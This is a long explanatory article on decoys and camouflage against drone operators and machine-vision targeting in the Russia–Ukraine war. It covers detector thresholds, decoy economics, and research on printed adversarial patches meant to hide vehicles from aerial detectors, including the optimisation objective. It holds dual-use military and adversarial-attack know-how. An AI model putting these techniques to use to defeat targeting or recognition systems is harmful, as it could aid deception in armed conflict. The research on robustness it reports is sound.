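# Decoys and camouflage against drone operators and machine-vision targeting

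## How a drone finds and identifies a target

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage to make an enemy strike the wrong target or miss the real one. A decoy imitates equipment or people so that the enemy mistakes it for the real thing. Camouflage is any covering or pattern that makes a real object harder to detect or identify. In the best-known example, the Allies set up a fake army group in Britain before the D-Day landings, with dummy tanks and aircraft, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. Those dummies only had to deceive people, because no machine of the time could recognize a tank in a photograph.

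In the Russia–Ukraine war, the enemy usually watches through a drone's camera. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, estimates in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that drones now carry out about 70% of strikes, up from roughly 10% two years earlier. Software increasingly helps to find and identify targets, and a plywood howitzer that fools a pilot may not fool the software. Whether a decoy has to fool the pilot, the software or both therefore depends on which tasks the pilot still does.

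### From camera image to strike

A drone strike goes through search, detection, identification, decision and final approach. In Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply roads, for example, each unit gets its own section of road and sends drones along it "in hunting mode", an officer of the First Azov Corps told The War Zone in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Intelligence supplies a list of the vehicles and cargoes to hit first, the officer said.

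Detection happens when something in the image stands out from the road and trees as a possible target. Identification determines what it is, such as a fuel tanker rather than a bus, or a real howitzer rather than a decoy. A person or a program then commits the weapon, and the attacker's legal duties take effect at that point. On the final approach the drone dives, often after jamming or terrain has cut its radio link.

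Camouflage mainly helps a target avoid detection. A decoy has to be easy to detect and then be mistaken for a real target at identification, which is harder because a closer look reveals more detail. Software can do any one of these steps and leave the rest to a person.

### Who or what picks the target

In the simplest arrangement, the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed, spots a vehicle, judges what it is and steers the drone into it. Many of these drones now trail a fiber-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Most units fly them 15 to 25 km, and supply along the front was still patchy in January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Deliveries then picked up. Ukraine's defense ministry delivered 92% of the previous year's total of fiber-optic drones in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered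 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. CEPA describes these simpler fiber-optic drones as dominating the battlefield, even though Volkov's own unit has drones with AI targeting.

With lock-on, a person chooses the target, and software then keeps it in view and steers the drone through the last several hundred meters (the distance given in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, 2026). This is useful because the strike can continue after the drone loses its link to the operator. Trench Art reports that Ukraine's short-range FPV drones got this ability on a large scale from 2025, and that its longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Russian operators also still have to identify the target, but their drones can increasingly pursue it from there, the analyst Kateryna Stepanenko says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine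 and Russia are getting closer*. In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, still described lock-on as the only use of machine vision at scale.

The software behind a lock is a tracker. In its basic form it takes the patch of image under the pilot's cursor and finds the closest match in the next frame, and it needs no information about what the patch shows. If the pilot picks a plywood howitzer, the tracker will steer the warhead faithfully into plywood. Trackers also slip without anyone's help. Footage from January 2024, described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armored vehicle and at the last minute swerve into a pile of debris. (The Lancet is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until its operator picks a target, then dives on it.)

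The Hornet, a US-made loitering munition, shows how small the difference between lock-on and full autonomy can be. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 of them in three months, a defense source told Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. Okunev (2026), who spent several days with a Hornet crew, reports in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* that the operator gives a "confirm" command and puts a cursor on the vehicle, and the software follows it to impact even if the driver speeds up or swerves. The German outlet BILD gave a similar account based on Azov's strike footage, cited by UNITED24 Media in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, but added that the software highlights objects before the operator approves one, which means the software already handles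 detection.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War goes further, saying in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet's guidance lets it select its target independently. The Azov officer's interview with The War Zone reconciles the two accounts. According to the officer, the Hornet and another drone, the Darts, can recognize a type of target and engage it without an operator, but the unit's policy reserves the decision for the operator. The officer also said that a person "usually" decides, which leaves room for exceptions. If so, only the unit's policy keeps the Hornet from choosing its own targets, and a strike video will not show whether the crew followed that policy.

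Ukrainian official statements also differ on whether software or a human selects the target. In June 2026 the defense ministry said that software on its mid-range drones identifies a launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target" (quoted in Konyk, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the ministry said at the same briefing that an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. Two months later, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, officials counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against Russian targets and said that a human operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement. Both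 descriptions may be accurate for different drones, but the ministry does not say which.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. In the best-documented use so far, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three civilians. Operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where software trained to recognize propane tanks was to pick the exact point of impact, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get around a building and missed the tanks.

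This account comes from one side of the war, from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined wreckage, but the physical evidence is fairly specific. The drones had cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator, and the roughly six that flew together emitted no radio signals. The Nvidia minicomputer on board was unencrypted, and the examiners say they could tell from its code which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Meduza says reporters photographed the modules of two other drones from the attacks, but its article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones over the city since May. Ukrainian intelligence has also found the same minicomputer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, though this shows only that the missile could run vision software.

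Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off trial in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to his account as retold in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The account comes from a manufacturer and describes an event about two years old, and a Ukrainian commander in the same article says that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has spoken of newer tests in Crimea. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and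 Russia's V2U drone has come closest. The Molniya fits that judgment reasonably well, since a person still chose the gas station.

### How an object detector works

When software finds the target, it uses an object detector, a program that marks objects in an image with a box, a class label and a confidence score. The input is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel of a color picture. A neural network passes small filters over the grid in many layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes, such as a row of wheels under a cargo bed. The network uses these combined responses to compute the position and size of a box for each of many candidate regions, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each class it was trained to recognize. A last step removes near-duplicate boxes around the same object.

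The network learns to recognize a truck from examples. People draw labeled boxes on thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its own boxes agree with theirs. Labeling takes a lot of work. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took 404 hours to label 12,214 gas wells for a Lockheed Martin system that searches satellite images. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence trains models on 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield. The network's score reflects how well a patch of image matches what it learned from such examples. A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance that a working truck is there only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them.

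The detector reports only boxes whose confidence score reaches a threshold, which its makers or users set. If the threshold is 0.4, the detector reports a vehicle that scores 0.62 but stops reporting it if camouflage lowers the score to 0.3. Camouflage only has to bring the score below the threshold, but it has to keep it there, because a drone's camera delivers many frames and the vehicle may score higher in the next one.

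### Two kinds of error and how to measure them

A false negative is a failure to report a target that is there, and it is the error camouflage seeks. A false positive is a report of a target where there is none, and it is the error a decoy seeks. Counting them gives the two standard measures of a detector. With TP for correct reports, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

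Precision is the share of reports that are right. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports.

An invented scene shows how the threshold trades missed targets against false alarms. Four real vehicles stand in a field with a dummy howitzer and a bright puddle. Three of the vehicles score 0.91, 0.78 and 0.45, and the fourth, which is camouflaged, scores 0.30. The dummy scores 0.55 and the puddle 0.35.

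| Threshold | Reports | Real vehicles among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With a high detection threshold, the system ignores decoys but misses half the vehicles. Lowering the threshold lets it find camouflaged vehicles, but also leads it to strike decoys. An army can exploit this by using decoys and camouflage together, because an opponent who adjusts the threshold to counter one becomes more vulnerable to the other.

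Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. One common way to compute it is to sort the boxes by score, note the precision each time a real target turns up, add up those values, and divide by the number of real targets. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, which usually means that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. In the invented scene, AP fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when the fourth vehicle put on its camouflage, while recall at the threshold of 0.4 fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Because a drone uses a single threshold in flight, a modest fall in AP can mean that the detector now misses a particular vehicle completely.

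Chern and colleagues reached a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.96 on aircraft in satellite images. Their gas-well detector did about as well in North Dakota, which was not in its training data, as in the regions it was trained on, but nobody was hiding the wells or building false ones. The one official figure from the war comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which says its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in its video streams, a recall of 0.7. The ministry gives no precision and does not explain how it counts dummies, so the figure does not show how often the software mistakes a dummy for real equipment.

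### What a person sees and what a detector scores

People and detection software may rely on different cues and so make different mistakes. Volkov told CEPA that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle, which is why operators double-check automatic locks. Few pilots would make that mistake for long. But software can also draw a box around a target a kilometer away that the person at the screen may not see at all, according to a remark that Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes in *«Знайшов – уразив»*. Both accounts are users' impressions and do not compare error rates.

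The difference between how people and software recognize targets affects how decoys should be built. The BBC reports that Ukrainian crews surround dummy guns with wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. These props match what a person expects to see around a gun, but whether they raise a detector's score depends on what its training images contained. Ukraine's ministry says its own software tells decoys from real equipment by comparing geometry, surface and engine heat, but Konyk's report of the claim contains no test results. Édouard Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk, has reason to promote decoys' effect on machines because his company makes them. Yet in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

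Russian forces may already be acting on the same idea. In November 2026 they were setting up mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory, posed as air-defense teams. Analysts quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) think the mannequins are probably meant to fool drones that pick their own targets, though they are guessing from photographs and video of the positions.

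## Decoy equipment in the Russia–Ukraine war

Mannequins are a late addition to the decoys in this war, most of which imitate weapons and vehicles and were designed to fool a person watching a screen. The BBC reports that there are many thousands of decoys, and that at least half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are imitations. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment gives a reason in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026): drones now watch so much of the ground that an army can hardly hide an aircraft, a launcher or a tank, but it can still place copies around the real one.

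### What each kind of decoy imitates

A decoy works only against sensors that detect the features it imitates. A plywood howitzer has the right outline in a daylight camera, but a thermal camera shows that its barrel is no warmer than the grass.

| Decoy | Sensor it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plywood or metal copy | Daylight camera | Flat-packed M777 howitzer |
| Inflatable | Daylight camera, and thermal camera if it holds a heater | Abrams tank, M270 rocket launcher |
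| Flat image | Camera looking down from a satellite or high-flying drone | Fighter jets painted on an airfield |
| Heat source | Thermal camera | Uniformed dummy with heating wire under its jacket |
| Reflector | Radar | Device that returns the echo of a tank |
| Transmitter | Radio intercept and direction finding | Imitation walkie-talkie traffic |

Crews often set up decoys within range of enemy fire, so they need to work quickly. Two people can assemble an M777 copy from the volunteer group Na Chasi in three minutes without tools, and the group told the BBC that it had supplied about 160. Inflatables are also light and quick to install, but a hit easily destroys them, while soldiers can screw a splintered plywood gun back together. Britain sends Ukraine flat-packed, printed models of tanks and air-defense systems. *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians*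 (Kostina, 2025) reports that Britain also wants Russia to overestimate how many weapons it has given Ukraine. Russian drones and satellites can now tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, Euromaidan Press reports, citing *The Times*, which may be one reason for the printed models.

Flat decoy images are meant to be seen from overhead. *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine* (Africk, 2024) describes plane-shaped white patches that appeared at Russia's Yeysk air base in the summer of 2023, which the Russians then painted to look like fighter jets. Similar decoys followed at other bases near Ukraine. A painted jet has no height, so it casts no shadow, and a pilot approaching at a low angle sees a stretched shape on the concrete.

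Radio decoys need no visible object at all. Maurin recalls that his first task in the Pokrovsk command post, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening. In November 2026 the Estonian company Clarum presented a device that imitates the signals of a HIMARS rocket launcher, according to Safronov (2026), in *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence*, though nobody has yet reported it in use at the front. (Russia also sends imitation strike drones against Ukrainian air defenses, but those deceive radar crews and not drone operators.)

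A decoy that fooled every sensor would be expensive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* cites a French military journal's requirements that a dummy match the original in looks, heat, radar echo, electromagnetic emissions and sound, and appear to explode and burn when hit. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, proposed mixing decoys of different quality instead. He suggested that Ukraine would need three inflatable models, three plywood ones and three high-precision ones to protect a delivery of Archer howitzers.

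### The wooden HIMARS launchers of 2022

HIMARS is an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine used it to destroy Russian ammunition depots from 50 miles away, and in July Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, told his generals to make long-range artillery their priority target. Ukraine put out wooden replicas of HIMARS. Russian drones spotted the replicas and transmitted their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which relied on the drones' mistaken identification and fired Kalibr cruise missiles.

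An anonymous senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles after a few weeks in the field, and that Ukraine was building more as a result. The official is the only source for the figure. The reporters reviewed photographs of the replicas, but not of the strikes. By March 2024, Ukrainska Pravda was giving the period as one week. It quotes prices of $1 million to $6.5 million for a Kalibr, so ten would cost $10 million to $65 million.

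Russian officials announced hits on Western rocket launchers nearly every week, and a US diplomat said they had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon had provided 16 and said it could account for all of them. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought Russian forces might have hit replicas and counted them as launchers. That is plausible, but Russia also often exaggerates its results, and the Post could not check how many launchers still worked, so the excess claims are not a reliable count of destroyed replicas.

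A large Ukrainian company built a drivable decoy launcher on a modified truck shortly before the first real launchers arrived. A source from the project told Ukrainska Pravda that only the sound of the gear changes distinguished it from a real one. A crew drove it around as bait for missiles, and specialists followed in a second vehicle to look for informers reporting its movements to the Russians.

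### What a howitzer copy costs the enemy

The volunteer group Reaktyvna Poshta builds plywood decoys of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600 each. The BBC reports that Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each, roughly 58 to 70 times as much as a decoy. Pavlo Narozhny of the group says that one decoy, nicknamed Tolya, survived at least 14 Lancets (about $490,000 worth) in more than a year at the front, while soldiers kept repairing it with tape and screws.

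The ratio also shows how seldom a decoy has to succeed. Suppose a copy costs $c$, a munition costs $m$, and a copy has a chance $p$ of drawing one munition before it is lost. On average the enemy loses more money than the builder spends if

$$p\,m > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{m} = \frac{600}{35{,}000} \approx 0.017.$$

The copies break even if one in 58 succeeds, and cheaper ones can break even at a lower success rate. Volunteers in Zakarpattia, in western Ukraine, make imitation Stugna anti-tank launchers out of metal, wood and drainage pipe, and have cut the cost of each from about $78–104 to $26. In a video from the front, a soldier says the Russians fire $20,000 worth of shells at each one.

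These calculations leave out the real guns that decoys save, which may matter more than the munitions. Let $q$ be the chance that a Lancet that hits a decoy would otherwise have destroyed a real howitzer worth $G$. Each strike on a decoy then saves $qG$ on average, in addition to wasting a $35,000 Lancet. If $q$ were one in ten, the guns saved would be worth more than the Lancets wasted if a howitzer cost more than $350,000, and an M777 costs far more than that. But nobody has published a value for $q$. It could be low, since a Lancet crew that finds no decoy may not find a real gun either.

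The calculation leaves out other benefits. A weapon that fires at a replica reveals its position, as DW points out, and the people and drones guiding it may reveal theirs. While a drone crew circles to check whether a howitzer is real, it is not searching for others. In 2022 US officials said that Russia's stock of precision missiles was running low and that export controls made it hard to rebuild, so using up ten Kalibrs may have hurt Russia more than their price suggests. But decoys also create work and danger for soldiers, who have to transport, assemble and repair them in places where they want the enemy to shoot.

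### Russia's inflatables and the Chinese imports

Russia bought at least 48 million rubles' worth of inflatable equipment in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. One supplier is the Russian company Rusbal, whose products include flat images, engine-heat simulators and radar reflectors. In November 2026 The Telegraph found cheaper models on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces, including decoy aircraft for a few hundred dollars. Militarnyi's summary names a Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, which advertises copies that also imitate the original's heat and radio emissions. Gauss also sells inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters with heat signatures, which are meant to suggest a hidden vehicle to an enemy who already expects camouflage.

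The size of this trade is uncertain. The Telegraph found that Russia had imported at least 10 billion rubles' worth of Chinese goods since the invasion under a customs code used by makers of military inflatables. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, converts this to about €110 million and presents the whole sum as dummy aircraft, tanks and launchers. But the code also covers sports and camping goods, as Militarnyi notes. *Пушки, танки и бассейны* (2026), published by the Russian state-funded outlet Life.ru, mocks the total for including inflatable swimming pools. Life.ru has an interest in playing the story down, but it is right that the import figure does not measure spending on decoys. The Telegraph also reports that earlier evidence had confirmed Russia's use of some Chinese models.

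### Placement and discovery

Even a realistic decoy looks suspicious in an empty field, so Ukrainian crews add wheel ruts, crates and toilets. These details can also fool people at close range. An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanized Brigade told the BBC that a visiting commander mistook decoy M777 howitzers for real ones and wanted to know who had ordered them there.

In another method the same officer described, a crew fires, quickly removes the real weapon, such as a mortar, and leaves a copy in its place. If the enemy saw the flash or traced the shells back to that spot, a drone sent to check will find a weapon where its operator expects one.

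Russian crews exploit the same expectation by pairing a visible dummy with a hidden firing position. In December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, standing in plain view. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, said in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that the real firing position is often close by and much better hidden. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone pilots search for the source and may find the dummy first. In another case Russian troops disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby. The dummy and the camouflage depend on each other, because pilots who believe they have found the target stop looking for the hidden one.

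Small inconsistencies give decoys away. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* describes a drone finding a cluster of tanks in a forest, where one that stood clear of the trees exposed the whole group as inflatables. A decoy that never moves is also suspicious, since real vehicles come and go. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable vehicles, therefore recommends moving them and using smoke machines to imitate exhaust. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, made a similar point about aircraft in 2024, saying that an inflatable F-35 fools nobody for long unless the base around it also shows the routine of a working squadron.

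Sources disagree about whether a decoy still helps once the enemy has recognized it. Talanov argues in Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* that it does, because an operator who has found one fake begins to doubt the next real vehicle, especially if the fake later turns up somewhere else. A Ukrainian decoy producer, speaking anonymously to Ukrainska Pravda, warned that careless use teaches the enemy to scout thoroughly before firing, which puts real equipment at greater risk. Both effects probably occur. Doubt slows the enemy at every target, but a crew that takes more time also gets better at finding real guns. Talanov has more reason to flatter the product than the anonymous producer, who was complaining about units that misuse it.

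### Strike videos as evidence

In June 2023, pro-war Russian accounts shared a video of a drone destroying a Ukrainian tank in a massive explosion. In Ukrainian footage released afterwards, a laughing soldier points at burning wreckage and says the Russians hit a wooden tank. If both clips show the same object, they are about as strong as public evidence of a successful decoy gets. More often, only one side has provided evidence. For example, Talanov says an M270 rocket launcher in a Russian strike video was one of his inflatables, but viewers have to rely on his ability to recognise his own work.

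Strike videos cannot show how often decoys succeed. Russian units publish strikes that they believe, or want others to believe, destroyed real equipment, while Ukrainian units and volunteers publish the ones that hit plywood copies. Nobody publishes flights in which a pilot recognized a copy and moved on. The footage therefore records false positives but not how many decoys pilots inspected, and both are needed to calculate a success rate. If half of the howitzers in a sector were copies, and pilots found both kinds equally easily and could not tell them apart, about half of the strikes should hit copies. Checking this would require strike logs from one army and placement records from the other.

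Reports of an enemy's decoys lean toward failures, while makers and their customers talk about successes. Ukrainian soldiers can report only the Russian decoys they recognized as fake. The dummy Kozerog is known because it failed, whereas a dummy that succeeded would appear in Ukrainian records as a destroyed launcher.

An anonymous decoy producer told Ukrainska Pravda that military experts believe proper use of dummies can cut equipment losses by 30–50%. This is the broadest claim of benefit, but the producer named no experts and no study. Ukraine's General Staff, which might have the data, called the subject too sensitive to discuss. Metinvest, a steel and mining group that had announced more than 250 mock-ups of guns and radars in 2023, later stopped giving details.

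Soldiers' demand for decoys is also evidence that decoys work, though weaker. The 33rd Brigade officer told the BBC that they work and that units need more. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* reports that Ukrainian Patriot batteries use decoys to mislead Russian targeting, and recommends that the US Army, which relies mostly on moving its batteries, use them too. People who rely on decoys to protect their own equipment have presumably seen them work at least sometimes, but none of this shows how much they help.

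### Decoys and disguises said to be aimed at software

Russia's roadside mannequins imitate mobile fire teams, small groups that shoot at drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published the footage that Militarnyi used, think the mannequins are meant to fool autonomous drones. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) credits a pro-war Russian channel with showing the positions and says only that they are meant to deceive Ukrainian drones.

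The mannequins would make sense even against drones without machine-vision targeting. Ukrainian drones had been attacking supply roads since the spring, Russia had sent fire teams to protect the traffic, and in May Ukrainian military intelligence struck some of those teams. A fake team could draw a drone away from a fuel truck or persuade its pilot to avoid that stretch of road. A detector trained to find people might well classify a mannequin as a person, but no one has shown how any drone or its pilot responded to one.

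Satellite images from August 2023 showed tires on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Tires later appeared on other types of aircraft. Some observers thought they were there to absorb blasts. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they were meant to confuse cruise missiles that find their target by image matching, but noted that nobody knew how well this worked.

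A missile of this kind compares stored reference data on its target with the image from its infrared camera on the final approach. Tires on a wing break up its heat pattern and clean edges, which makes the match worse. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use infrared imaging on the final approach, and its own Neptune missile reportedly had a land-attack version with a similar seeker.

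In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that many computer-vision models have trouble recognizing a plane from above if someone puts tires on its wings. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), shows that Moore called this a "classic unclassified example". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took the remark as official confirmation of its theory. The remark is weaker evidence than that, because in that passage Moore did not mention Russia, missile seekers or anyone's reason for using tires. A model trained to recognize planes from thousands of labeled pictures also works differently from a seeker that compares a scene with stored references, and tires could defeat either one, both or neither.

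Moore's remark is still the most direct public statement by a military official that a cheap physical disguise can make recognition software fail, although Moore did not name the model or give an error rate. Moore used the example to argue that soldiers who notice the tires should be able to label new pictures and retrain the model quickly themselves. If an update takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the day after it arrives.

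## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

Someone with a copy of a detector can compute a pattern that lowers its confidence score for a vehicle, then print the pattern, called an adversarial patch, and lay it on the vehicle's roof. Patches often work very well in digital tests, but printed ones seen from the air have been much less effective. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a test of printed patches on model vehicles in which the detector still found the vehicle in all 21 photographs that counted. Other work from 2026 reports that camouflage covering the whole vehicle worked well in physical tests, though under much easier conditions.

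### How the computation works

To compute a patch, a program keeps the detector's trained network fixed and adjusts the pixels of the patch instead. It pastes a random pattern onto the vehicles in some images, runs the detector, calculates which small change to each pixel would lower the score, makes those changes and repeats the process with other images. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, both work this way. In one formula, the program looks for the patch $P$ that achieves

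$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(x \oplus t(P)\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

Here $x$ is an image, $t$ is a random change to the patch's size, rotation and lighting, and $x \oplus t(P)$ is the image with the changed patch pasted in. The detector gives candidate box $i$ the score $s_i$. The formula uses the maximum score because one confident box is enough to reveal a vehicle. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many images and random changes. Without that average, the program would find a pattern that hides the vehicle in one photograph but fails in the next frame, after the drone has moved.

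The other two terms keep the pattern physically realistic. NPS, the non-printability score, rises as the patch's colors move away from those a printer can reproduce. TV, the total variation, adds up the color differences between neighboring pixels, so it penalizes fine speckle that a distant camera would blur. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. For strips laid around a car, Woo and Lee found that patches computed without the smoothness term lowered the detector's scores by 33%. A moderate smoothness weight raised the reduction to about 80%, but a very heavy one cut it to 47% because the pattern faded into almost a single color.

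The calculation uses the detector's internal weights, so an army that lacks the enemy's software would have to compute its pattern on a similar detector and hope that it also works against the enemy's.

### Aircraft on a screen

Adhikari and colleagues designed patches to hide parked aircraft, which are hard to cover quickly with nets. They assumed that software would screen drone footage and pass only its detections to an operator, so a person would never see an aircraft the software missed. They tested the patches on satellite and Google Earth images against an early version of the widely used YOLO detector.

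A patch one-tenth the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box reduced average precision to 37.8%. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the aircraft, the researchers also tested random noise of the same size. The noise left average precision at 94.0%, so nearly all of the small patch's effect came from its pattern. A patch twice that width and height reduced average precision to 5.6%, but noise of the same size reduced it to 52.3%, so about half of the larger patch's effect came from covering the aircraft. A patch beside the aircraft had much less effect, as did one in duller colors.

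Adhikari and colleagues did not print any of these patches. They expected printed versions to work about as well, because other researchers had already used printed patterns to hide people from ground-level cameras.

### Real vehicles filmed from above

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of printed patches in the California desert. The team computed the patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector. In digital tests, the patches sharply reduced detection. The mean average precision of one version, trained on drone pictures of a military Humvee, fell from 0.71 to 0.02, while an unoptimized patch of the same size left it at 0.71. The team then printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 m) square, fixed them to a Jeep's roof or laid them along its route, and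 filmed the scene from a drone, mostly from about 120 m. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked.

On screen, these patches worked as both decoys and camouflage, because the detector reported many nonexistent objects inside them and often missed real vehicles nearby. The printed patches had neither effect in the desert. Yet close-up phone pictures of the prints did produce false detections, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 0.3 m per pixel, so on the ground it would have been 48 m across, 40 times the width of the print. In one on-screen example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect.

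If scale explains the failure, the failure is weaker evidence against patches in general. The team randomly varied the size while computing only one of its patches, and only between half and double, far short of a factor of 40. Later work on clothing suggests that accounting for size makes a large difference. In a digital test in *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a pattern computed for several apparent sizes hid a person from Faster R-CNN 93% of the time, compared with 59% without that step.

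A year before the desert test, Du and colleagues reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) that the effect transferred to the physical world when they put printed patches on and around real cars. Woo and Lee also report tests of printed patterns on real cars, seen from heights of about 40 and 60 m. However, the caption of their results table credits Du and colleagues, so the two papers may describe the same experiment.

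In that table, a sheet about 1.2 m by 0.8 m on the roof cut the detector's average score to between 0.20 and 0.34 of its normal level from 40 m, and to between 0.21 and 0.75 from 60 m. At the lowest of these ratios, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.18, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would miss it. At the highest, the car would score 0.68 and the detector would report it. Strips around the car had worked best on screen but did worse than roof sheets in reality. Woo and Lee think this is because small placement errors and changes of view shift the strips relative to the car, while a roof sheet moves with it.

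It is also unclear how much of the printed effect came from the pattern. Woo and Lee's digital test of roof patches included a random patch as a control. The random patch lowered mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, a drop of 36 points, while the optimized patch lowered it to 6.0%, a drop of 50. The pattern mattered more by average score, which fell 73% with the optimized patch and 29% with the random one. The table of printed results lists no plain sheet for comparison.

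### Separating the pattern from the object

Shrestha and colleagues included such a comparison in every simulated test and planned for printing from the start. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and computed one version of their patch using only the colors the printer had produced, which were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. They also kept the patch small enough to fit on a flat panel of a vehicle and removed detail too fine for the camera to record.

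This last limit is severe. A decal 2 m wide, seen at 0.056 m per pixel, spans only

$$\frac{2.0\ \text{m}}{0.056\ \text{m per pixel}} \approx 36\ \text{pixels}.$$

The digital pattern is 256 pixels wide, so each camera pixel blends a block of about seven by seven pattern pixels, or roughly 50. With the same camera looking straight down, the decal would span about 71 camera pixels from 20 m and 24 from 60 m.

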